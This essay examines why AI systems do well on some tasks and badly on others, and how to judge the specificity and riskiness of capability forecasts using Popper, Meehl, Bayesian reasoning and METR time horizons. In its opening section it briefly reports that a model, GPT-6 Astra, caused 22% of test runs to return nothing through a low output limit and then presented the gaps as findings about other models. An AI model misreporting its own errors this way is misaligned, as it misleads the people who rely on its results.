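# Which explanation of uneven AI capability makes the sharpest near-term predictions

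## Five explanations for why AI is good at some tasks and poor at others

Uneven capability, or "jaggedness", is the tendency of AI systems to do very well on some tasks and badly on others that people find about equally hard. It makes forecasting difficult because success at one task is a poor guide to success at similar ones. Writers on AI have offered five main explanations. They suggest that AI does well where training data are abundant, where answers are easy to check, where little of the skill is unwritten know-how, where tasks are short, or where companies have put in the most effort. These explanations imply different predictions for some tasks, so results over the next year or two could in principle favour some explanations over others.

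AI performance in late 2026 varied widely between tasks. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture bearing on the prime numbers. A month earlier, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models the ordinary work of the research group Epoch AI and graded the output as they would a colleague's. The two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average, a failing grade. Coding and data analysis went better than work that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, Astra set such a low output limit for the models it was testing that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a finding about those models.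 Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with newer models in November, and none of the six met the standard expected of an employee.

The lapses have become harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked the newer Claude model to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The result covered 35 major works and had no major errors that he could find, and he estimated that it would have taken people months. But the first version was a dull website with tests, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem within minutes after Mollick pointed it out, but it noticed neither on its own. Mollick is not sure how much of this came from a weakness in the model and how much from his own vague request.

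AI capability is uneven even within mathematics. Gowers (2026) wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* in August, days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. He reasoned that if models beat all humans at every part of mathematics, they would already have produced far more results, given their speed. Results have come faster since, which weakens the inference. Gowers wanted a crisp classification of the problems that suit AI but did not have one. The five explanations attempt something similar for tasks in general.

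### Where the phrase "jagged frontier" comes from

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced the phrase in a 2023 working paper, since published as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some working unaided, some with OpenAI's GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 plus a short introduction to prompting. About half the consultants worked through 18 tasks in developing and marketing a new product. Those with AI finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work. The other half worked on a business problem that the firm's staff had chosen because GPT-4 was likely to give a convincing but wrong answer. Of the unaided consultants, 84% solved it, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who also had the introduction to prompting.

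In *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, a post announcing a study he co-wrote, Mollick compared AI's abilities to an invisible fortress wall, with towers that jut out and stretches that fold back. GPT-4 could write a sonnet but not a poem of exactly 50 words, because it handled text in fragments that do not line up with words. The study measured people using AI, but most writers now apply the term "jagged frontier" to the systems themselves.

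The observation is older than the phrase. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that machines found high-level reasoning easier than basic perception. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, add that a system is jagged only by comparison with people, and they propose a measure. For each task $i$, take the model's score $x_i$, subtract the human average $\mu_i$, and divide by the human standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

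$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these $z_i$ across tasks, after extreme values are capped. A model that is above or below people by the same amount on every task scores zero. In the paper's worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was above average on both, by 2.29 and 0.47, and the index fell to 0.91. Two tasks are far too few to characterise a model, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge, but they illustrate how fast a low score can rise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page gives a score of 99.9% on a later puzzle set from the same series.

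### How a model learns: imitation, then practice

Four of the five explanations concern what a model can learn in training, and some of them depend on how training works. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages. In the first, pre-training, developers feed the model a huge amount of recorded material, mostly from the internet. A language model is trained at this stage to guess the next word. When it guesses badly, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it, and over many repetitions the guesses improve.

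Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, shows how guessing words can amount to acquiring a skill. His example is the sliding-tile puzzle in which a player puts 15 numbered tiles in order. He writes each solved game as a sentence in a language of 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the gap, and a full stop for "solved". The first 16 symbols record the starting board, and each later symbol records which tile moves. A model that can continue such a sentence correctly is solving the puzzle, but it needs recorded solutions to learn from.

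The second stage, post-training, includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to rewarded attempts. The reward sometimes comes from people's ratings. For mathematics and code, it can come from an automatic check, such as whether the answer is right or the program passes its tests. Developers then need a supply of problems and a reliable check, but not a worked example for each problem. Another difference, according to *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026), is that a model practising against a reliable check need not stop at the level of the best human workers.

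### The five explanations

Data abundance is the explanation closest to the first stage. The more recorded examples there are of people doing a task, the better a model should do it. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) uses AI models to score over 19,000 job tasks from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, with data abundance as one of the criteria. In its reference examples, debugging software should be automated early because there are billions of examples online, while adjusting industrial machinery by feel and sound should be automated late.

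Verifiability, the ease of checking, belongs to the second stage. Models should improve fastest where a machine can test a proposed answer quickly, cheaply and reliably. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* presents this idea, as do remarks by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that Willison (2025) reproduced. Models should therefore improve early at writing mathematical proofs for a proof-checking program and late at business strategy, since Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* observes that nobody has a good way to tell now what will work years later.

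Other writers stress tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and cannot fully put into words. Little of it therefore appears in the training text, and it is hard to turn into a marking scheme. Schaal's examples are copying data from paper forms into a spreadsheet, which AI should be able to do early, and inspecting a venue to see whether it suits a customer's event, which should take longer because the inspector has to know where to look for problems.

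According to the task-length explanation, how well AI does a task depends on how long the task would take a skilled person. Errors have more chances to build up in a long job, so AI should be able to do a ten-minute bug fix well before it can do a project of several months. Researchers track this with the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an older comparison in which AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours.

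Another explanation is commercial effort, which depends on the companies rather than the task. If it is right, models should be best where developers have directed the most money, staff and training. In *The Shape of AI*, Mollick argues that companies concentrate on whatever is holding their models back, and gives mathematics as an example. Models should become good early on at making slide decks, which he says every major AI company has worked on. They should become good later at dealing with one university's grant-management portals, because a system built for that job would probably have only one customer.

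Toner also lists two other possible explanations: hostile settings, where someone is trying to make the AI fail, and work that needs a physical presence. The second probably explains much of why robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, a figure *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* takes from the 2026 AI Index.

### Why past successes hardly separate them

Programming is the most obvious success of recent AI, and all five explanations fit it, so someone who held any one of them in 2022 could see programming today as confirmation. Programmers have posted their code, bugs and repairs online for decades. Tests check a program automatically. The context is mostly written down in the code base, which a user can give to the model whole. Tasks range from a one-line fix to a system that takes years to build, so models could begin with short tasks and move up to longer ones. And software is a large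 and lucrative market in which AI companies are themselves customers.

Programming is not unusual in this respect. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink had an AI model score nearly 18,000 job tasks on eight properties that make reinforcement learning feasible, including how verifiable the output is, how long the chain of decisions is and how soon feedback arrives. A single underlying factor accounted for 69% of the variation in scores, and all eight properties rose with it. Some of that may be an artefact, because the model scored all eight properties of a task together and an overall judgement of the task could have influenced each score. Still, if tasks that are easy to check also tend to suit reinforcement learning in other ways, a long list of successes will do little to show which property mattered.

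Tacit knowledge is a partial exception because it ran in the opposite direction to the other factors in Schaal's scores. Occupations with plenty of digital examples also tended to require long experience. The data abundance and tacit knowledge explanations would therefore rank much of the world's work in opposite orders. This result depends on Schaal's scoring instructions, which treated tacit knowledge largely as a matter of training and seniority, even though some knowledge that takes years to learn, such as a surgeon's textbook anatomy, is fully written down.

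Better tests come from particular tasks on which the explanations part ways. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found that power plant operators rank high for reinforcement learning but low on a standard index of exposure to language models, since their work has checkable outcomes and can be simulated but involves little text. Musicians and chief executives show the reverse. Creative work divides the explanations differently. Published stories are plentiful, yet *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), which covers 42 tasks in seven creative domains, offers evidence that neither written criteria nor automatic checks capture all of what people prefer. On a plain reading, the five explanations sort four sample tasks like this:

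| Task | Data abundance | Ease of checking | Tacit knowledge | Task length | Commercial effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a small bug in a well-tested program | early | early | early | early | early |
| Rebuilding a large, well-tested program over several months | early | early | early | late | early |
| Writing an excellent short story | early | late | late | early | unclear |
| Running a power plant's control room | late | early | unclear | unclear | late |

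Commercial effort is also the only one of the five explanations that allows two companies' models to have different strengths, because the other four concern the task, which is the same for everyone. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which have similar overall scores on Epoch AI's capability index (166 and 164). Astra set a record in mathematics with 170, while Fable led in software engineering by 167 to 164. Different priorities at the two companies would produce this pattern, but so might differences in training method that weren't intended to favour either field.

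When a prediction is made matters as much as which task it covers. In 2023 Mollick listed basic mathematics among the things that were surprisingly hard for language models. Now that AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, each explanation can account for it: computers can check proofs, the literature is vast and written down, models can keep going for longer, and companies went after the subject. The proof doesn't test these accounts, because they were given after the result was known. A forecast made today that AI will run a control room competently before it writes an excellent short story would test ease of checking against data abundance, and the outcome would count against one of them. A forecast that AI will get better at fixing small bugs would not help to choose among the five explanations.

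## How to tell whether a prediction is specific and risky

A prediction can be specific, risky, confident or accurate, and it can have any one of these qualities without the others.

A specific prediction allows only a narrow range of results, for a task and a date that the forecaster fixes in advance. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario about AI automating its own research, made one when it predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, would reach 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, so the prediction was wrong.

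A prediction is risky if an informed person who did not accept the explanation behind it would think it unlikely. At the start of December 2024, the best models solved 2% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. A forecast that some model would reach 24% within the month would have been risky. It would also have been right, since OpenAI reported roughly that score for its o3 model before Christmas.

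Confidence is the probability a forecaster assigns to a prediction. Someone who is 99% sure that AI will be better at programming next year is very confident but has risked almost nothing.

In a survey of 421 people, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecast was accurate, but it was not risky, because it measured what informed people expected.

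### What a prediction rules out

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a theory is scientific only if its predictions risk being wrong. Popper (1957), in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child. Popper came to see that ease as a defect. He imagines one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. Adler's theory explains both, because the first man may have needed to prove to himself that he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue.

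Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that the sun's gravity bends starlight, so that stars close to the sun should appear to have moved slightly away from it. Astronomers could check this by photographing the stars during an eclipse and comparing the picture with one of the same stars at night. Finding no shift, as everyone before Einstein would have expected, would have counted heavily against the theory. Popper concluded that "the more a theory forbids, the better it is."

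He adds in a footnote that this is slightly too simple, because about half of Einstein's shift also follows from classical physics if light behaves like a stream of projectiles. Starlight would therefore bend under either theory, and only the size of the shift could distinguish them.

Popper's two men suggest a quick test for any explanation, the opposite-outcome check: would the explanation, as worded, have fitted the opposite result equally well? All five explanations of uneven capability can account for AI's success in mathematics. But suppose models had still been failing at research mathematics in 2026. Proponents of data abundance could have said that worked examples of research-level proofs are scarce, and proponents of tacit knowledge that mathematicians rely on a feel for which approach is promising. Proponents of the other three could have said that most published proofs are not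 in a form a machine can check, that hard theorems take years, and that pure mathematics earns very little money. Because each explanation could have accounted for failure as well as success, the success supports none of them much. A proponent could have avoided this by stating beforehand which kind of mathematics AI would succeed at first, and by when.

### How much a prediction tolerates

Popper's advice doesn't include a numerical measure of how risky a prediction is. The psychologist Paul Meehl wanted one, because he thought theories in his own field relied on predictions too weak to fail. Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, imagines a theory of the weather. If the theory correctly predicts rain at some time next April, nobody is impressed. If it correctly predicts rain on seven of the thirty days, people may notice but will probably put it down to luck. If it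 correctly predicts which seven days, they should start to take it seriously, since there are about two million ways to choose seven days from thirty. Getting the inches of rain right on each day would be more impressive still.

Meehl (1990), in *Appraising and Amending Theories*, turns this into a measure. It compares the range of results that a prediction tolerates with the range that people thought possible beforehand, which he calls the *Spielraum*, German for "scope". Nalborczyk, in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, sets out the formulas:

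$$\text{Intolerance} = 1 - \frac{\text{range tolerated}}{\text{range possible}} \qquad \text{Closeness} = 1 - \frac{\text{size of miss}}{\text{range possible}}$$

The index is the product of the two. The size of the miss is the distance from the result to the nearest edge of the predicted range, or zero if the result falls within the range.

Suppose a benchmark score could plausibly end the year anywhere from 25 to 95, a range of 70 points. A prediction of 70 to 75 covers 5 of those 70 points, or about 7%. If the score is 30 today, the prediction "it will rise" covers 30 to 95, which is 65 points, or about 93%.

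| Prediction | Result | Intolerance | Closeness | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 to 75 | 72 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 70 to 75 | 78 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 70 to 75 | 40 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| It will rise | 72 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

The second row shows why an index is needed. Strictly speaking, the narrow prediction failed, but a near miss on a narrow range is better evidence than a hit on a range that covers nearly everything. A prediction of direction alone is weak even in psychology, where the effect could go either way. Meehl showed in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967) that in a large enough study, the chance of finding a difference in the predicted direction approaches one half whether or not the theory is any good. Such a prediction is even weaker for AI benchmarks, because forecasters usually ask about the best score so far, which cannot go down unless somebody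 changes the test.

The third row looks wrong, because a prediction that missed by 30 points should not get more than half marks. Hogarty (2000), in *Risky Predictions and Damn Strange Coincidences*, found the same problem in simulations, where a prediction's precision affected the index far more than its accuracy did. Meehl offered the index as a rough and tentative tool, and it would be a mistake to rank forecasters by it. The index also treats every score in the possible range alike, so a correct prediction of 70 to 75 gets 0.93 whether everyone expected 72 or 40. It therefore measures how specific a prediction is but not how risky it was, which depends on what people would have expected without it.

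### Why a good fit proves little

Probability theory brings in those expectations directly. Bayes' rule for comparing two explanations, A and B, after seeing a result is:

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{result})}{P(B \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid A)}{P(\text{result} \mid B)}$$

The last fraction is the probability of the result if A is true, divided by its probability if B is true. Under any one explanation, the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 100%, so if they are spread over many outcomes, each outcome has only a small probability.

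The range from 25 to 95 contains fourteen bands of five points. Explanation A gives the band from 70 to 75 a probability of 60% and spreads the other 40% evenly over the remaining thirteen, about 3.1% each. Explanation B fits any score, so it gives each band about 7.1%. If someone starts out thinking A and B equally likely and then learns that the score was 72, the probability of A rises from 50% to 89%, because that result was 8.4 times as probable under A as under B (60 divided by 7.1). B also allowed a score of 72, but its probability falls to 11%. A score of 52 would have lowered the probability of A to 30%.

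If an explanation C also gives 60% to the band from 70 to 75, a score of 72 does not help us choose between A and C, however narrow the band. The five explanations are in the same position when they all imply that AI will get better at fixing small bugs. Meehl makes the Bayesian point in terms of "expectedness", the probability of an observation before anyone makes it. Followers of Popper and of Bayes both want a successful prediction to have low expectedness, though they disagree about much else.

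In *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), psychologists Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler made a related complaint about theories with adjustable quantities, which a theorist can tune until the theory matches the data. They argued that a close match alone gives readers little of what they need to decide how far to believe the theory. Readers should also know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and whether any of them were likely in the first place. Roberts and Pashler found no theory in the history of psychology that rested mainly on good fits and led to demonstrable progress. Vanpaemel restates the requirement in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior* (2020), writing that a theory must have survived a test it might plausibly have failed.

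The explanations of uneven capability are stated in words, not equations, but a proponent can still adjust them after the fact by deciding how much data counts as "abundant" or whether a task was "really" easy to check.

AI benchmark scores are also less exact than they look. OpenAI reported a score of about 24% for o3 on FrontierMath, but the highest score Epoch AI measured for the same model was closer to 19%. Epoch AI first reported that the best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, was 66.3% at the end of 2025, and later corrected it to 72.6%. That correction would have refuted an explanation that ruled out any score above 70%.

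### The AI Digest survey as a baseline

To call a prediction risky, we need a record of what informed people expected at the time, because memory is unreliable. We have a fairly good record for 2025. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, ran a public survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. According to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), respondents forecast the best score on five benchmarks by the end of 2025, the combined revenue of three AI companies, OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were, and the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's biggest problem. Every question was optional and came with background information, including the best result so far. The aggregate forecast was the median of the respondents' median forecasts.

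Epoch AI, which wrote up the results with the organisers, gives these figures for the benchmarks and revenue:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: seven open-ended machine-learning problems (1.0 = expert's reference solution) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems in Python | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
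| Cybench: tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high, while those for OSWorld and Cybench were 13 and 20 points too low. Revenue was nearly double the forecast.

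Some of the starting values were out of date. The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The starting revenue figure used a number for OpenAI from August 2024, and Epoch AI later put the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Even from that total, revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, whereas many respondents seem to have expected it to double or triple. The RE-Bench result comes from only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. The organisers did not count o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified under their resolution criterion, the rule fixed in advance for deciding what happened, because it came from taking the best of five attempts.

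OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which makes the FrontierMath forecast look better than it was. Of the respondents on the survey's leaderboard, 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after it, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The median forecast from before the announcement was already too low by the end of December 2024, a year before the date it was meant for, and the median from after it turned out too high. The combined forecast of 40% hides these opposite errors. A baseline therefore needs a date, just as a prediction does, because forecasting 24% on FrontierMath was risky on 1 December, but by Christmas that score had already been reported.

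The respondents were also an unusual group. The organisers recruited them through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and that four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. These views are common among people who work on AI safety and much rarer elsewhere.

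The survey is therefore a better baseline for judging the riskiness of forecasts of fast progress than of slow progress. Almost anyone would have considered it risky to forecast much faster progress than these respondents expected. The respondents would also have found a forecast of much slower progress risky, but many computer scientists may already have expected that.

The choice of questions is a more serious limit. A program scores the answers on all five benchmarks, and most of the tasks are the clean, self-contained kind on which several of the explanations predict that AI will do well. The survey had no questions about short stories, control rooms or anything else on which the explanations make clearly different predictions, so it supplies a baseline mostly where they agree. The organisers ran the survey again in January 2026, so forecasts for this year are on record too.

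### Scoring stated probabilities

Respondents could also give a range that they thought was 80% likely to contain the result. If people judge their own uncertainty well, about 80% of such ranges should contain it. The actual shares were 87% for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. The revenue ranges were too narrow, but the respondents were all forecasting the same number, so one surprising year for AI sales was enough to make many of them wrong at once. Showing that they were overconfident in general would take many questions.

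For questions with a yes-or-no answer, the usual measure is the Brier score. If $p$ is the stated probability, and $o$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, then

$$\text{Brier} = (p - o)^2$$

A lower score is better, and saying 50% always earns 0.25. The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, $p_{\text{actual}}$:

$$\text{Log score} = -\ln(p_{\text{actual}})$$

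A lower log score is also better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.69. Under both the Brier and log rules, forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they actually believe. The rules differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. Someone who says 99% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and a log score of 4.6. Saying 100% and being wrong gives an infinite log score, which no later forecasts can offset.

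The survey's questions about OpenAI's danger ratings show how this works in practice, and how much can hang on a resolution criterion. The median respondent gave 60% to a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% to a higher rating for models' ability to act autonomously. Both happened, for Brier scores of 0.16 and 0.12. The median was 30% for a higher rating on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. During 2025 OpenAI replaced its rating system, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave that question unresolved. Epoch AI's write-up counts it as a yes, which earns the median forecast 0.49. With that question included, the average over the three is 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% every time. Without it, the average is 0.14, which is respectable. (A fourth question, on persuasion, dropped out because OpenAI had stopped rating it.)

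A good Brier score is evidence about a forecaster, not about an explanation. Anyone can lower their average score by forecasting near-certainties, so a fair comparison uses the baseline's score on the same questions. Even a forecaster who beats the baseline may have done so through good contacts or by extrapolating from past scores, in which case the explanation doesn't deserve the credit.

### From an explanation to a prediction

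To test an explanation, a prediction should follow from it and not just be something its proponent also believes. One way to check is to ask whether the proponent would have to change the forecast if they gave up the explanation. If not, the result is at best weak evidence for or against the explanation.

The SWE-bench Verified forecasts illustrate this. Some respondents told Epoch AI why they expected a high score. Some argued that coding tasks suit models trained to reason step by step, others pointed to the companies' incentives, and others noted that benchmark scores usually climb quickly once they pass the halfway mark. Any of these reasons could lead someone to forecast 88%. The actual score was 80.9%, but the miss didn't count against any particular argument, and Epoch AI's write-up still judges all of them broadly right.

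Even a prediction that does follow from an explanation never follows from it alone. Meehl writes the full form as

$$(T \wedge A \wedge C) \rightarrow O$$

where $T$ is the theory, $A$ the extra assumptions, $C$ the conditions of the test and $O$ the predicted observation. If $O$ does not occur, then at least one of $T$, $A$ and $C$ is false, but logic does not settle which. One of Meehl's examples is an experiment on whether social fear affects how people see. If it finds nothing, the theory may be wrong. Or the questionnaire may have failed to pick out shy people, or the assistant whose job was to make them nervous may not have managed it.

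For AI, suppose that $T$ is the ease-of-checking explanation, and that someone derives from it a score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified by a certain date. The derivation needs at least these assumptions:

- the benchmark's tests really do tell good repairs from bad ones;
- companies train their models on tasks of this kind;
- computing power and training methods go on improving at about the present rate;
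- somebody runs the best model under the agreed rules and publishes the score.

The number 90 comes almost entirely from the third assumption. The explanation implies that software should improve sooner than tasks whose results are hard to check, but not how fast. So a comparison between two tasks usually tests an explanation better than a forecast for one of them. A general slowdown or speed-up in AI affects both tasks, so comparing them removes much of the uncertainty about the overall pace.

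Broad outlooks on AI have the same problem as explanations. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Even if one group had been clearly more accurate, that would have been little evidence for its outlook, because a person can expect rapid benchmark gains and still think human-level AI is decades away if they consider benchmarks a poor guide to it.

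*Addressing the theory crisis in psychology* (Oberauer and Lewandowsky, 2019) describes research in which theories do not strongly imply any particular hypothesis. Such a theory suggests where to look for effects that would support it. An explanation of uneven capability of this kind may still help a company decide where to try AI first. But if a search finds no such effects, that is only weak evidence against the theory.

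When a prediction fails, its proponent may try to keep the explanation by blaming an assumption. Popper distrusted such rescues, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes that he accepted that a single contrary observation is never enough in practice to refute a theory, because measurements can also be wrong. Meehl, following the philosopher Imre Lakatos, is more permissive. He considers a rescue worth attempting if the theory already has "money in the bank", meaning it has correctly predicted results that would have been improbable without it. The revised assumption should also lead to new predictions that pass their own tests.

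The shortfall on SWE-bench Verified offers a small test of this rule. Someone who had expected 88% could argue that faulty problems in the benchmark keep every model from scoring above about 80%. This is a legitimate defense because it has consequences that others can check, as Epoch AI did. Other analyses suggest that only 5% to 10% of the problems are faulty, and 87% of the problems have been solved by at least one of the models that Epoch AI has run. The defense therefore probably fails, but the explanation behind the forecast could still be right, because nobody has shown that the forecast's other assumptions held.

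### Five questions for every explanation

Five questions cover most of what can go wrong between an explanation and its test.

1. Is there a date? Without one, a prediction that has not come true is merely early. "In the next few years" is an escape clause, wording that lets an explanation survive a failure.
2. Is there a quantity? It need not be exact. A range will do, or an order in which two things will happen.
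3. Is the task defined independently of the result? If people decide that a task was easy to check only once AI has mastered it, then AI will always turn out to be good at tasks that are easy to check.
4. Does a rival explanation imply something different? Forecasts about fixing small bugs fail on this one.
5. Which outcome would count against the explanation? Popper wanted theorists to agree on this before the test, because afterwards there is nearly always an assumption to blame.

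The earlier forecast that AI will run a power plant's control room competently before it writes an excellent short story does well on the fourth and fifth questions, because the explanations based on ease of checking and data abundance imply opposite orders. But it has no date, so it would not be proven wrong if neither ever happened. "Competently" and "excellent" are also vague enough that people could dispute the result.

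A better version might be that, by the end of 2027, an AI system will pass a simulator examination for control-room operators at the mark required of people, while fiction editors who do not know which stories are by AI will still prefer published human stories at least 70% of the time. This prediction has a date and two quantities, and people other than the forecaster define both tasks. It still assumes that some company will train a model for control rooms. If none does, a failed examination would be little evidence about ease of checking. The forecaster would therefore make the prediction conditional on a serious attempt and define beforehand what counts as one. To find out how risky the prediction is, someone would have to ask a few hundred informed people what they expect on both tasks, as AI Digest did for its benchmarks.

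## Task length: numerical forecasts and the question they answer

Task length is the easiest of the five explanations to put numbers on, because people already measure work in hours. Most of the numbers come from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do without help. METR introduced the time horizon in 2025, and several forecasters have since extended its trend line to particular dates. On the whole, their forecasts have done well. But most forecasts about task length predict how fast AI will improve, and such a forecast can come true without explaining why AI is better at some things than at others.

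### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, started with 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files probably contains a password, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, and speeding up a financial program by rewriting parts of it for graphics chips takes about 8 hours. The longest take around 30 hours.

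The researchers then timed skilled people doing the tasks, in more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. The researchers estimated the length of any task that had no successful timed attempt.

Each AI model also attempted each task, about eight times, with tools that let it write and run code. Success rates generally fell as tasks got longer. To sum up that fall in one number, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

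$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success on a task of length $t$, $h$ is the time horizon, the task length at which that chance is 50%, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls with length. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so doubling the length lowers the odds of success by the same factor whether the task grows from 10 to 20 minutes or from 10 to 20 hours. With a $\beta$ of about 0.87, roughly the average on METR's tasks, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of tasks that take about 12 minutes, 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks.

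A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people who are skilled but new to the project, though people often misread it as the time the model spends working or the time an experienced employee would need. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Experienced employees can also be much faster. When Kwa and colleagues compared times on some real repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At that ratio, a repair that takes a contractor five hours might take a maintainer anything from 17 minutes to an hour.

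### Forecasts built on the trend

In March 2025 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about an hour. The best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024. Extending these trends 20 months to November 2026 gives about 7 hours at the slower pace and 32 hours at the faster one. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The faster trend's forecast was much closer, even though Kwa and colleagues had put little confidence in that trend because it rested on only seven leading models.

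METR's headline forecast isn't due yet. When it announced the paper in 2025, METR expected AI to carry out month-long projects if the six-year trend continued to the end of the decade. METR counts a month as 167 working hours, and different versions of the paper put the arrival of that horizon somewhere between mid-2028 and early 2031. Reaching it from 27 hours takes 2.6 doublings. At the current pace, AI would get there in about September 2027, and even if growth fell back immediately to one doubling every seven months, it would get there in mid-2028. So the forecast is more likely to prove too slow than too fast, at least for tasks like METR's. Month-long "projects" may involve more than those tasks do. One of the paper's main authors points out in a January 2026 note for METR that most months-long human work requires collaboration, whereas all of METR's tasks are self-contained.

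Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in September 2025 that models would be able to work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. If we read this as a 50% horizon of eight hours, it came true in February, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours. But Schrittwieser gave no success rate, and an employer would probably want one higher than 50%. At 80% reliability, Opus 4.6 could manage tasks of only a little over an hour. The forecast also wasn't very risky. The best horizon when he made it was 2 hours 17 minutes, for OpenAI's GPT-5, and extending the seven-month trend from there gives 6.6 hours by the end of June 2026.

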